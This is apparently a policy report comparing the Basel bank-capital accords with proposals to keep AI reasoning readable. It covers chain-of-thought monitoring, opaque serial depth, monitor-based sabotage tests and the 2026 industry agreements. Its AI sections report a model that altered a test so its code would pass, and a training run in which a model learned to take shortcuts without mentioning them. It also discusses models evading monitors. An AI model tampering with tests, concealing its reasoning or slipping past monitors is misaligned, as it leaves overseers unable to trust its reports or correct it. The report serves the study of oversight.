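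The Federal Reserve approved the stress-test reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). On 1 December, Bowman told Congress that she expected a final vote on the Basel rules within the month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The Board has scheduled that vote for 10 December. The agenda includes both the new risk-based rules and the surcharge, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed 2026), an investor newsletter that cites the official meeting notice.

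### Waiting for Washington

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority first planned to apply the rules from January 2025. It moved the date to July 2025, then to January 2026, and in January 2025 it announced a further delay to January 2027. It said this last delay would allow time for American plans, including their timing, to become clearer, and it also cited competitiveness and growth. In July 2025 it proposed delaying the rules on internal models for trading risk until January 2028, again because other countries' plans were unsettled. It kept January 2030 as the date for the full output floor, so banks will have a shorter phase-in.

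The European Union began applying most of the package in January 2025 but postponed the trading-risk rules, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027. Both times, the European Commission's reason was to keep competition fair, because European banks compete with American ones more directly in trading than in lending to households. EU law allows the Commission to postpone the trading rules by up to two years in total, or to soften them for up to three, if other major countries depart from the standard or are late in applying it. The two postponements used up the two years, and in late 2025 the Commission began consulting on softening the rules.

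Canada had started applying the rules early, but in February 2025 its regulator stopped raising the output floor until further notice. It cited uncertainty about when other countries would apply the rules, and promised banks at least two years' warning before any further increase.

These delays look like the regulator's dilemma, except that the British and European statements imply that both would go ahead if the United States did. Here are invented payoffs for a British regulator with that preference.

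| | The US applies the rules | The US does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain starts now** | 3 | −2 |
| **Britain waits** | 1 | 0 |

Britain does better by starting now if the United States is going to act, since waiting only delays the benefit of safer banks, but it does better by waiting if the United States is not. With these numbers, starting now is better on average only if Britain thinks the chance of American action is above 50%. At 70%, starting is worth 1.5 on average and waiting 0.7, while at 40%, starting is worth 0 and waiting 0.4.

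On this account, doubt about when the United States would apply the rules was enough to make Britain and the EU delay. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that even the March 2026 proposal did not supply a reliable date. But a regulator that only wanted to ease the burden on its own banks would give the same public reason for delay, and outsiders could not tell the difference while the United States was undecided. Once the American rule is final, a regulator that was honestly waiting for it has no further reason to postpone.

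In 1987 the United States was the country most eager for a common standard, and it had one of the two markets that foreign banks most wanted to enter. After 2017 it was the main source of doubt about whether states would keep to the Basel III rules. Britain or the EU could in principle have made American banks' access to their markets depend on American compliance, but both want those banks' business, and neither tried.

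### Grades without penalties

The Basel Committee's main response to a member that falls short of the standards is to publish the fact. Since 2012 it has organised peer assessments, in which supervisors from other member countries compare a country's published rules with the Basel text. They grade each part of the rules, and then the whole, as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. The Committee also regularly publishes which members have adopted which standards. It can't fine a country, suspend it or authorise others to retaliate.

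In December 2014 the Basel Committee published its assessments of the EU and the United States. It rated the EU "materially non-compliant" overall, partly because European law exempted many derivatives contracts, including most of those with non-financial companies, from the capital charge for the risk that a trading partner's credit weakens. The EU also allowed banks to hold less capital against loans to small businesses. The Committee rated the United States "largely compliant" overall but gave it a lower grade on securitisation, where Congress had barred regulators from relying on the credit ratings that the Basel method used.

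The EU and the United States have kept their departures from the Basel rules. The EU retained the derivatives exemption and in 2019 extended the small-business discount to larger loans. Congress left in place its ban on using credit ratings in regulation. Several smaller members, by contrast, amended their rules during their assessments to earn a better grade. Few investors need a Basel grade to judge an American or European bank, but a grade would matter more to smaller members if their banks depend on foreign supervisors and investors who have little other information about them.

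The assessments also cover only part of what determines a bank's capital. Assessors can't grade a rule that a country hasn't adopted, so a long delay may hurt a country's grade less than a small deviation in a rule already in force. They review the text of the rules, and a country's grade wouldn't fall if its supervisor approved optimistic models under a perfectly worded rule. They also compare national rules only with the international minimum. The United States could adopt all of Basel III, earn the top grade, and still lower its banks' total capital requirement by cutting the surcharge and the stress-test buffer.

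In May 2025 the central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee repeated that they expected every member to apply Basel III in full, consistently and as soon as possible. Britain had delayed its start by a year that January, and the European Commission announced its second postponement in June.

### Loosening together or settling on a common core

On a pessimistic view, competitive equality has become a reason to loosen the rules. In 1987 it was a reason to raise Japan's standards to the American and British level, but countries can also restore equality by lowering their own. American banks pointed to Britain's 3%, Britain and the EU pointed to American delay, and Canada pointed to all of them. Each step was modest, and each regulator could present it as a response to another's. The clearest case is the trading-risk rules, which the EU had already put into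 law and then postponed twice for reasons unrelated to their quality.

The main members are still adopting the same framework, which supports a more favourable view. Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and the EU apply most of it. American regulators who voted against the 2023 plan proposed another instead of dropping the project, and Aiken and colleagues describe the new plan as generally consistent with the international standard. Before its release, JPMorgan's Daniel Pinto was hearing that it would be "quite aligned" with Europe's approach, according to The Edge Singapore. The new plan is stricter than Basel requires in one respect. It would abolish banks' internal models for credit risk, the kind that understated defaults in Germany, and make the largest banks use a standard method for all their loans.

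Supporters of this view add that some of the earlier rules were too heavy. The opening remarks in the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026), made almost two decades after the crisis, justify the changes on the grounds that regulators should re-examine their rules over time. Large American banks have more than doubled their capital since the crisis, adding over $1 trillion, so a 4.8% cut in the requirement leaves most of the post-crisis tightening in place. The 1.4% increase from the Basel III part alone matches the BIS estimate for large international banks as a group, although the two start from different national rules. By that standard, the 16% increase proposed in 2023 was unusually large.

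Much of the disagreement arises because some people look at how countries measure risk and others look at how much capital they require. The methods of measurement are becoming more alike, while the amount of capital that Britain and the United States require is falling. Both can happen under a common minimum, because a country can cut requirements it has added above that minimum without breaking the agreement. Whether the cuts are wise depends on how much capital banks need. Barr and Bowman disagree about the evidence on that question, much as economists do.

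The delays are harder to defend. If a rule is too strict, the remedy is to amend it, as the United States has proposed to do. Postponing a rule because a rival has not adopted it keeps the old one in force, along with the trading-risk models whose weaknesses led the Committee to replace it.

### The case for leaving the accords

William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC until the end of 1985, wants the United States to withdraw from the accords. Unlike the banks, he objects that the rules are too weak. In *It's time for the US to withdraw from the Basel capital accords*, he argues that a standard negotiated among many countries is bound to be weaker than one a country with strong supervision would write for itself, and that it lowers standards in such countries. He adds that each version has taken about ten years, far too slow for the markets it governs, that the rules rest on "complex and dubious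 models", and that a process run by central banks favours a handful of giant banks.

His points about the delays and the models are well supported. His claim that the accords lead countries with strict rules to loosen them is weaker, since the accords set only a minimum. The United States kept a stricter leverage ratio and its own surcharge for years while belonging to the Basel Committee, and the pressure to lower them came mainly from American banks. The accords may still have helped those banks argue their case by making it easy to describe any requirement above the minimum as an unfair extra.

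Isaac also believes that the countries with the strongest banks win in the end, and he cites the huge losses and retreat of Japan's banks as proof. But that retreat came only in the 1990s, so a regulator who relied on this argument in the 1980s would have had to tell American banks to keep losing customers for years until their rivals failed.

Isaac proposes returning the Committee to its early form, in which supervisors met to exchange information and help one another, but each country chose its own rules. That arrangement lasted for more than a decade, during which bank capital in several member countries kept shrinking.

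## Proposals for a shared limit on AI reasoning and plans that humans cannot read

Rival AI developers have no equivalent of the Basel accords, but since 2025 researchers at several of them have argued that developers should keep their models' reasoning readable. In 2026 these researchers began to debate what a common rule should limit.

A developer can allow its AI systems to carry out only plans that human reviewers understand. It can also require them to reason in words that people can read. The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts is called its chain of thought.

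### Plans and reasoning

A rule that humans must be able to read AI plans has an obvious place in the researcher Eric Drexler's open agency model. In this model, some AI systems propose plans, others criticise and compare them, people choose one, and separate systems carry it out within set limits. Because these steps are separate, reviewers can reject an unreadable plan before any of it is carried out, which they could not do with a single agent that plans as it acts.

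Suppose a hospital group asks an AI system to cut its costs, and the system proposes a 600-step plan in plain English. One step moves the laundry contract to a smaller firm, another buys a car park, and another retrains nine pharmacists. Reviewers can read every step and confirm that each is legal and affordable. The system predicts savings of 12%, but the plan is still opaque because nobody can explain how the steps would produce those savings or what else they would do. The plan might be a clever reorganisation, or it might leave every hospital dependent on one supplier.

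A rule on plans would require the group to reject a plan that saves 12% if the reviewers cannot understand it. If the best plan they understand saves 7%, the capability lost to the rule is 5 percentage points of savings.

A rule on reasoning would help here only if the system's chain of thought revealed the reason for the car park and somebody found the passage. In other cases, a rule on reasoning is stricter than a rule on plans. If a system recommends changing one supplier after a long internal calculation that nobody can read, reviewers can understand the plan but can't check the reason for it.

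A rule on plans is closer to what people ultimately want, but it would be hard for rivals to share. Whether a plan is understandable depends on the reviewer, so a developer could comply by choosing reviewers who are easily satisfied. AI agents also take far more steps than people can review. Today's models already produce readable reasoning, a second AI system can check it quickly, and outsiders can partly judge from a model's design how much of its reasoning has to appear in words. This is probably why most recent proposals concern reasoning.

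### Why models think in words

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers through a fixed stack of layers. Results from the top of the stack return to the bottom only through the token the model has just written, which becomes part of its next input. The model can do a short calculation in one pass through the layers, but for a long one it has to write down intermediate results, much as a person doing long division needs paper.

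In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, on coding tasks. They found that reading the reasoning could be far more effective at catching cheating than looking only at what the model did. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, describes a model that wrote in its chain of thought that it would "fudge" a test, then altered the test so that its code would pass.

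In July 2025, about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations jointly published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The paper describes readable reasoning as a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. Monitorability means how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing and why, usually by reading its chain of thought. The paper recommends that developers build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results, and weigh them alongside capability when deciding what to train or release, but it does not commit anyone to doing so.

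The opportunity to read a model's reasoning is fragile partly because a developer can build a model that reasons without writing. Such a model feeds the numbers from its top layer directly back into its bottom layer instead of first turning them into a token. Researchers call this latent reasoning or, informally, neuralese. A token chosen from 100,000 possibilities carries at most about 17 bits of information, while 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each can hold up to 80,000 bits. A model might therefore reason more efficiently in numbers, but people can't yet read those numbers reliably.

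Delaney and colleagues see a coordination problem much like the regulator's dilemma. A developer that keeps its AI's reasoning readable may fear that a rival will switch to newer designs that humans cannot read and undercut it. They suggest voluntary agreements between companies, national rules or an international agreement, depending on how much developers lose by keeping reasoning readable and how much society gains. They also want outside researchers to develop ways to oversee the newer designs, in case efforts to keep reasoning readable fail.

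### Estimates of the capability cost

Nobody knows how much performance a developer gives up by keeping reasoning readable, and it will be hard to tell until a model that reasons in numbers beats the best models that reason in words. Around the time they published their paper, Delaney's team asked an informal group of technical AI safety researchers about this. Their median guess was that neuralese, or reasoning in numbers, would be ten times as efficient as reasoning in words by the time developers build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. One member of the team thought that if the gain were more than about threefold, probably no agreement could hold developers back.

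This is very weak evidence. The answers varied hugely, the respondents were a mixed group, and they were predicting the performance of a technology that nobody had used at full scale. It is also unclear how a tenfold gain would affect a developer's costs. If written reasoning accounts for half the cost of running a model, making it ten times cheaper would cut the total by 45%, which is a large saving but much less than a tenfold advantage over rivals.

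Evidence from practice is limited. Zvi Mowshowitz's *astra is hard to monitor* (2026) quotes a report in The Information that a limited form of hidden reasoning had improved the performance of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. If so, a limit on such reasoning would probably reduce capability, but the report gives little indication of whether the reduction would be closer to 5% or to tenfold.

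Delaney's team acknowledged that a temporary agreement has its own risk. If developers held back for a few years and the agreement then collapsed, they could all apply their accumulated computing power to the newly allowed designs at once. AI capabilities might then jump, which could be more dangerous than a gradual change.

The industry's own guidance mostly avoids the question of cost. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by large AI developers, recommends four norms in Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026):

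- Developers should create standard tests of monitorability and report the results.
- All else equal, they should not train a chain of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, they should prefer designs that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods of reading models give similar insight.
- They should treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and designs.

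A developer that would lose capability by preserving readability can always argue that all else is not equal. The fourth norm goes a little further, since in the Forum's example a developer gives up a slight gain in capability to avoid a large loss of readability. The Forum does not say what a developer should do when the gain is large, and it adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

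### A test of outcomes

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic proposed that laboratories should agree on results and leave the choice of design to each developer. A laboratory would use a model internally only if the model could not carry out sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The test would work roughly like this:

1. Testers give the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task in a simulated workplace.
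2. They make a serious effort to bring out the model's ability to complete the side task unnoticed, since they want to know what it could do and not just what it usually does.
3. A monitor of similar capability looks for the harmful conduct, using whatever tools the laboratory uses in practice, including any that examine the model's internal numbers.
4. If the model gets past the monitor, the laboratory holds it back until it has improved the monitoring or undone the change that weakened it.

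The proposal appeals to people on both sides of the argument about neuralese. A laboratory that thinks it can understand a model's internal numbers can show that it does by passing the test. The test also covers models that become harder to monitor just because they are larger or more capable. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement from the laboratories, or a call for government action, instead of a full ban.

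A year earlier, *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) made a related proposal. A developer would show that its model lacks dangerous capabilities when it cannot write out its reasoning, and that monitors can detect any dangerous capabilities it gains by doing so. Hubinger's test combines the two findings into one result, which is simpler but shows less about why a model passed.

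Critics replied that an outcome test starts the argument at a bad time, after the laboratory has paid for the model. Suppose a laboratory has spent $2 billion on a model, and the model gets past the monitor in 6 of 200 attempts. The laboratory can object that the testers coached the model too heavily, that the simulated workplace was unrealistic, or that a new monitor has since fixed the problem. Some of these objections may be right, and Hubinger himself thought the hardest part was deciding how much coaching is fair. But the laboratory has a strong incentive to believe the answer that favours it, much like a bank that sets its capital requirement with its own model. Going back to an earlier design would mean repeating an expensive training run, so the critics expected laboratories to settle for half-measures.

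Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because a monitor that misses 1.5% of attempts has about a 5% chance of catching all 200. The test also covers only the kinds of misconduct testers have thought of, while a chain of thought sometimes reveals problems nobody was looking for.

The harm from a new design might also appear gradually. Suppose that existing models can, without writing down any reasoning, do tasks that take a person 4 minutes, and that this figure doubles each year. Models with the new design also start at 4 minutes, but their figure triples each year. When the first such model appears, the test shows no difference. A year later the figures are 8 and 12 minutes, a gap that the laboratory could attribute to better training. After three years they are 32 and 108, but by then the laboratory may have built everything around the new design.

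A defender of the test answered that it is easier to get a laboratory to drop a design once there is clear evidence of harm. This is reasonable, because without a test the laboratory has to give up a real gain based on a theory. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the evidence would arrive in time.

### A limit on opaque serial depth

The alternative is to limit a model's basic design, or architecture, before training begins. That requires a way to measure how much a design lets a model think without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of computing steps between one readable point and the next.

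In their method, each step handles at most two numbers, and steps that can run at the same time don't add to the depth. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, because the model can add two pairs at once and then add the results. A toy network with one input, two layers of four units and one output has a depth of 9:

- The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and then applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
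- The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function, which takes 4.
- The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3.

The true depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same thing. Finding that circuit is usually impractical, so the method gives an upper limit. For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models the formula is:

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂(number of tokens)

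At the maximum text length, this comes to 11,662. The figure is 4,490 for the smallest model, which has about one twenty-seventh as many parameters. So much larger models of the ordinary kind are only moderately deeper, and doubling the text length adds only 20 steps.

Changing the design has a far greater effect. In the next table, each pass through a layer counts as one step, and the figures are for a hypothetical model with 100 layers that processes 10,000 tokens.

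| Design | Longest chain of unreadable steps |
|---|---|
| Standard model with a written chain of thought | 100 |
| Model that also passes internal numbers from each token to the next within a layer | 10,100 |
| Model that feeds the numbers from its top layer back to the bottom | 1,000,000 |
| Model with a lasting memory that nobody can read | No limit |

In a standard model the chain ends after 100 layers, when the model writes a token. In the second design it can go up through 100 layers and across 10,000 tokens. In the third it can go through all 100 layers again for each token. A common rule could set a maximum chain length that allows the standard model, even at much larger sizes, and excludes the other two designs. Like the Basel leverage ratio, this limit would not depend on the regulated party's own estimate of risk.

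### Deciding what counts as readable

The measure depends heavily on which points people count as readable. DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts a whole passage and revises it repeatedly instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares it with the corresponding ordinary model, which has a depth of at most 21,235.

| Are the intermediate drafts readable? | DiffusionGemma's depth, upper limit | Compared with the ordinary model |
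|---|---|---|
| Yes | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| No | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

A developer could therefore pass or fail the same limit depending on a judgment about the drafts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested two ways to make that judgment. One is to check whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text alone. The other is to ask whether training pushed the text towards ordinary human language or something else.

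In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) developed the second approach into a more specific standard, which they describe as fairly permissive. A point in the computation counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images. The developer must not have added new symbols without a human meaning, or changed the model so that it treats the old ones as a code for other data. The developer also must not have tuned the output at that point through small continuous adjustments to make it more useful to later layers. Under this standard, outsiders can work out a model's depth from its design, training method and intended use before it is trained.

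This deals with the critics' main complaint about outcome tests, but the measured depth stays the same even if ordinary later training makes the chain of thought illegible in practice. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation because they want to separate today's models from radically different ones, and they consider it harder to say how much training is too much. They call the measure an imperfect proxy and want developers to test monitorability directly as well. They also warn that a shallow model might pick up dangerous skills by learning from a deep model's output.

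### What a limit on depth would miss

Astra's release tested these ideas on a real product. The Information reported that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth", which means passing the same text through some layers more than once before writing a token. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, warning that OpenAI could "massively increase the recurrence" later. In a model with 100 layers, two passes give a depth of about 200 and a hundred passes about 10,000, so a developer that has mastered the technique can greatly increase the depth without inventing anything new.

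OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its current frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. If that is right, a limit that left room for ordinary growth would have allowed Astra. But Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. It could do more without written reasoning and had more control over what it wrote. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

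OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the decline to greater capability, and said neither the new design nor direct training on the chain of thought was the main cause. Mowshowitz doubts that capability explains all of it, because the fall was larger than expected from earlier trends. If OpenAI is right, a depth limit would not have prevented the decline. If the extra passes did contribute, a small increase in depth can matter more than one would expect from its size. A limit would still be useful against designs hundreds of times deeper, but developers could lose much of their ability to monitor models without reaching the limit.

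Some people at OpenAI took this as a reason to give up on the chain of thought as a long-term principle. Joshua Achiam argued that it was always too fragile to rely on and that coordinating everyone around it would be a mistake. Another employee, who posts as roon, thought the goal should be to preserve monitorability by any method, and expected tools that read a model's internal numbers to match chain-of-thought monitoring within a year. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did not expect such tools to work well that soon. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied to Achiam that a safeguard's likely failure later is a poor reason to break it now, when nobody has a replacement. Achiam's objection is stronger against a permanent rule than against a temporary one. The Frontier Model Forum's preference for readable designs, for instance, lasts only until other methods give similar insight.

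### Google's training accident

A rule could also require that a model's reasoning look honest, but an accident at Google suggests that a developer might meet this requirement without making the model any safer. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a good score without doing the task as intended) also applied to what the model wrote in its chain of thought. The main figures are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

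| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Judging by the model's reasoning, the problem appeared to have shrunk by more than half, but the solutions showed no decrease and, if anything, an increase. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from about 11% at the start to about 36% at the end.

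Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was not based on the reasoning. The model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Still, the run was small and not part of any released model, and features that suggest a shortcut are only an indirect measure of how many the model took. The penalty probably made shortcuts less visible, but there is no evidence that it made them rarer.

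The episode supports the Frontier Model Forum's advice against training a chain of thought to "look nice", but developers may find that advice hard to follow. Anthropic has also trained on its models' reasoning by accident, according to Mowshowitz. Developers may also have reasons to do so deliberately. In OpenAI's 2025 experiments, a small amount of training against a monitor that read the reasoning made models more capable and better behaved. The Forum accepts that future research might favour supervising each step of a model's reasoning, even if that makes the reasoning somewhat harder to monitor.

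A limit on opaque serial depth would not have caught the change, because the penalty did not alter the model's design. Hubinger's test would have been more likely to catch it, but only if the testers could find the shortcuts without reading about them in the model's reasoning.

### Combining the rules and publishing the evidence

Some critics of the outcome test therefore wanted to combine it with a limit on architecture. The limit would rule out the most worrying designs before a laboratory had spent much on them, and the test could catch problems that arise in training. The critics also suggested that laboratories publish their test results, checked by outsiders, without having to reach a pass mark. Laboratories have less reason to dispute the test method if they lose nothing by a bad result.

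Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (September 2026) asks companies to report the range of opaque serial depth across all their general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes prototypes used only for research, since abandoning a design is cheaper at that stage. To make the figures easier to compare, companies could give each depth as a multiple of a publicly downloadable model's depth.

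Outside evaluators would check the reports. They could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, so they would not necessarily need to see a secret design. Pachocki's "factor of two" shows why such checks would be useful, since the public had only his word for it. The evaluators would also see the full results of each company's monitorability tests, run some tests of their own, and publish what they found, perhaps every six months.

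Redwood Research also wants each company to publish a policy on designs that allow much more hidden reasoning. In it, the company would explain how it identifies such designs, what evidence would convince it that one can be safely monitored, and how it intends to weigh performance against monitorability. A company could still choose performance, but competitors and governments would at least know that it had.

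AI agents that work in teams could share parts of their internal memory and so exchange information that humans cannot read, with only a small increase in measured depth. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to describe how their agents communicate, in addition to reporting depth figures.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories, including OpenAI, to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. According to TNW, the report must include five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. These samples let outsiders check a company's tests, but they may reveal little about reasoning that never appeared as text.

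*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes four indicators for developers to publish. Two cover how natural the language of a model's reasoning is and how faithfully it reflects what the model is doing. The other two measure how well monitors detect misconduct and how much seeing the reasoning helps them. An audit in the paper found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each left out at least one indicator, but that each indicator had been reported by at least one frontier developer.

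## Which conditions of the banking agreement hold for AI rivals

In September 2026 the leading American AI developers signed a joint safety agreement, but it did not limit their models' reasoning or plans. The regulators who agreed on bank capital in 1988 had several advantages, including a workable common measure and control over markets that foreign banks wanted to enter. AI rivals have only some of these advantages.

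### What AI rivals accepted in 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September 2026. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, xAI. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, to give the staff in charge enough authority, to bring in outside assessors, and to have an independent board committee review their progress.

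Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce these promises. The phrase "morally binding" is Trump's. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force added dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

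- **31 December 2026:** Each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **31 January 2027:** Each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance.

The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that they should also monitor models around certain "critical areas", which nobody has fully defined. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

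The Accord's wording also appears to let each company write its own minimum standards, so a developer could meet every deadline even if nobody can read its model's reasoning. The 1988 banking agreement set the same 8% capital minimum for every bank, and a bank below it had to raise capital or shrink.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the commitments a start. The Basel Committee also began modestly, by describing its members' different rules without trying to reconcile them. If the auditors publish comparable findings, those findings could supply the common terms a later limit would need, but the Accord's published deadlines do not require the auditors to publish anything.

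A second agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. It has no deadlines or common limits on risk, so it doesn't restrict performance either.

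Here is how the two cases compare on eight conditions that helped the banking agreement.

| Condition | Banks in 1987–88 | AI rivals in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few enough parties | Twelve countries, led by two | Few developers, but China is outside both agreements |
| Control over access | New York and London | Chips and cloud computing |
| Earlier failures | Herstatt and the Latin American debt crisis | The Hugging Face break-in |
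| Harm across borders | Yes | Yes |
| A cost small enough to share | Yes | Unknown |
| A common measure | Rough but usable | Possible for designs, not for plans |
| Supervisors able to inspect | Yes, with legal powers | Mostly by consent |
| Time to correct mistakes | Years | Possibly months |

### Few developers in two rival countries

Only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, far fewer than the banks the 1988 accord covered. An agreement would not need every country either. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which adapts parts of Basel III to AI, argues that a common baseline among the United States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would do a lot to stop developers from moving to wherever the rules are weakest.

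So far, the parties have not all signed the same agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta signed only the Accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call. The American government sponsored the Accord but did not join the Call, and China has joined neither.

China's absence matters most. American banks' main complaint in 1987 was about Japanese competitors, so an accord without Japan would not have answered it. A limit on AI that left out China would leave American developers with much the same complaint. But Japan was an ally whose banks badly wanted to stay in New York. Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

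The two countries do meet in wider forums. In July 2026 the United Nations convened all 193 member states in Geneva for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. AI executives also joined the G7 leaders at Évian that summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as drifting apart over the same period. In September a group of heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", and Future of Life Institute's *White House Working Group on AI* links to a response. These meetings may build support for a limit, but the Basel Committee made faster progress in 1987 after two countries with a common interest had agreed between themselves.

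AI companies also face a legal problem that banks did not. In 1988 bank supervisors agreed on a rule with one another and then imposed it on their banks, so no bank had to promise a rival anything. The signatories of the AI Accord, however, are the competitors themselves. If competitors agree among themselves to limit how well their products perform, they risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that weaken competition.

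The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that chatbot subscribers have already sued, treating company leaders' public support for slowing AI development as an illegal agreement. They filed the suit on 18 September, eleven days before the Accord. Public statements are much looser than a contract, and the suit may well fail, but in the meantime it gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about a common limit.

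Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). An industry standards body would also face antitrust risk. The Frontier Model Forum can recommend that developers prefer readable designs, but if it made them give up performance, it would look much more like a cartel. A limit that governments impose avoids most of this risk.

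### Chips and cloud computing in place of New York and London

The threat of losing access to New York and London helped bring other countries into the 1988 accord. For AI, the obvious equivalent is computing power. American companies design most of the advanced chips that developers use for training, TSMC in Taiwan makes them, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines that TSMC needs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest cloud computing businesses. A few allied governments could therefore make it very hard for a developer that rejected a limit to get computing power. Mehta suggests linking compliance to export controls.

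But a threat to withhold chips works only if the other side can get chips by complying. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. China would have to believe that accepting a limit on opaque plans would bring it more chips, even though the controls exist largely to slow its progress. The restrictions also encourage China to build its own chips, which weakens the threat over time.

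The threat of losing access to customers is even weaker. A bank has to lend to earn money, but an AI developer can benefit from a model it never sells, such as by using it to design the next one. Mehta notes that product rules mostly take effect when a company releases a model, and that purely internal systems largely escape the EU's AI Act. If a country banned an opaque system from its market, the developer could still use it at home.

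The government with the most power over access also has to want the limit. In 1987 the United States wanted a common standard enough to press Japan to accept one. In 2026 Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and his administration's Accord relies on companies policing themselves.

### The payoffs with a larger gain from breaking the limit

In the earlier banking example, each regulator valued tighter rules at 3, and a country that didn't tighten its rules took business worth 5 from its rival. The gain could be much larger with AI, because a more capable system might give a state an advantage in science, in the military and in building better AI. Suppose two states each value a limit on opaque plans at 3, but the one that ignores the limit takes an advantage worth 20 from the other.

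| | B limits opaque plans | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits opaque plans** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets −17, B gets 20 |
| **A does not** | A gets 20, B gets −17 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

As in the banking example, each state does better by not joining, whatever the other does. If A limits opaque plans, B will join only if losing access to chips or markets would lower its payoff by more than 17. The penalty in the banking example had to exceed only 2, so the minimum here is more than eight times as large, although the prize is four times as large.

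The penalty must be even larger if B might escape detection. If B has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is only half the full amount.

| Gain from breaking the limit | Penalty needed if detection is certain | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | more than 2 | more than 4 | more than 8 |
| 10 | more than 7 | more than 14 | more than 28 |
| 20 | more than 17 | more than 34 | more than 68 |

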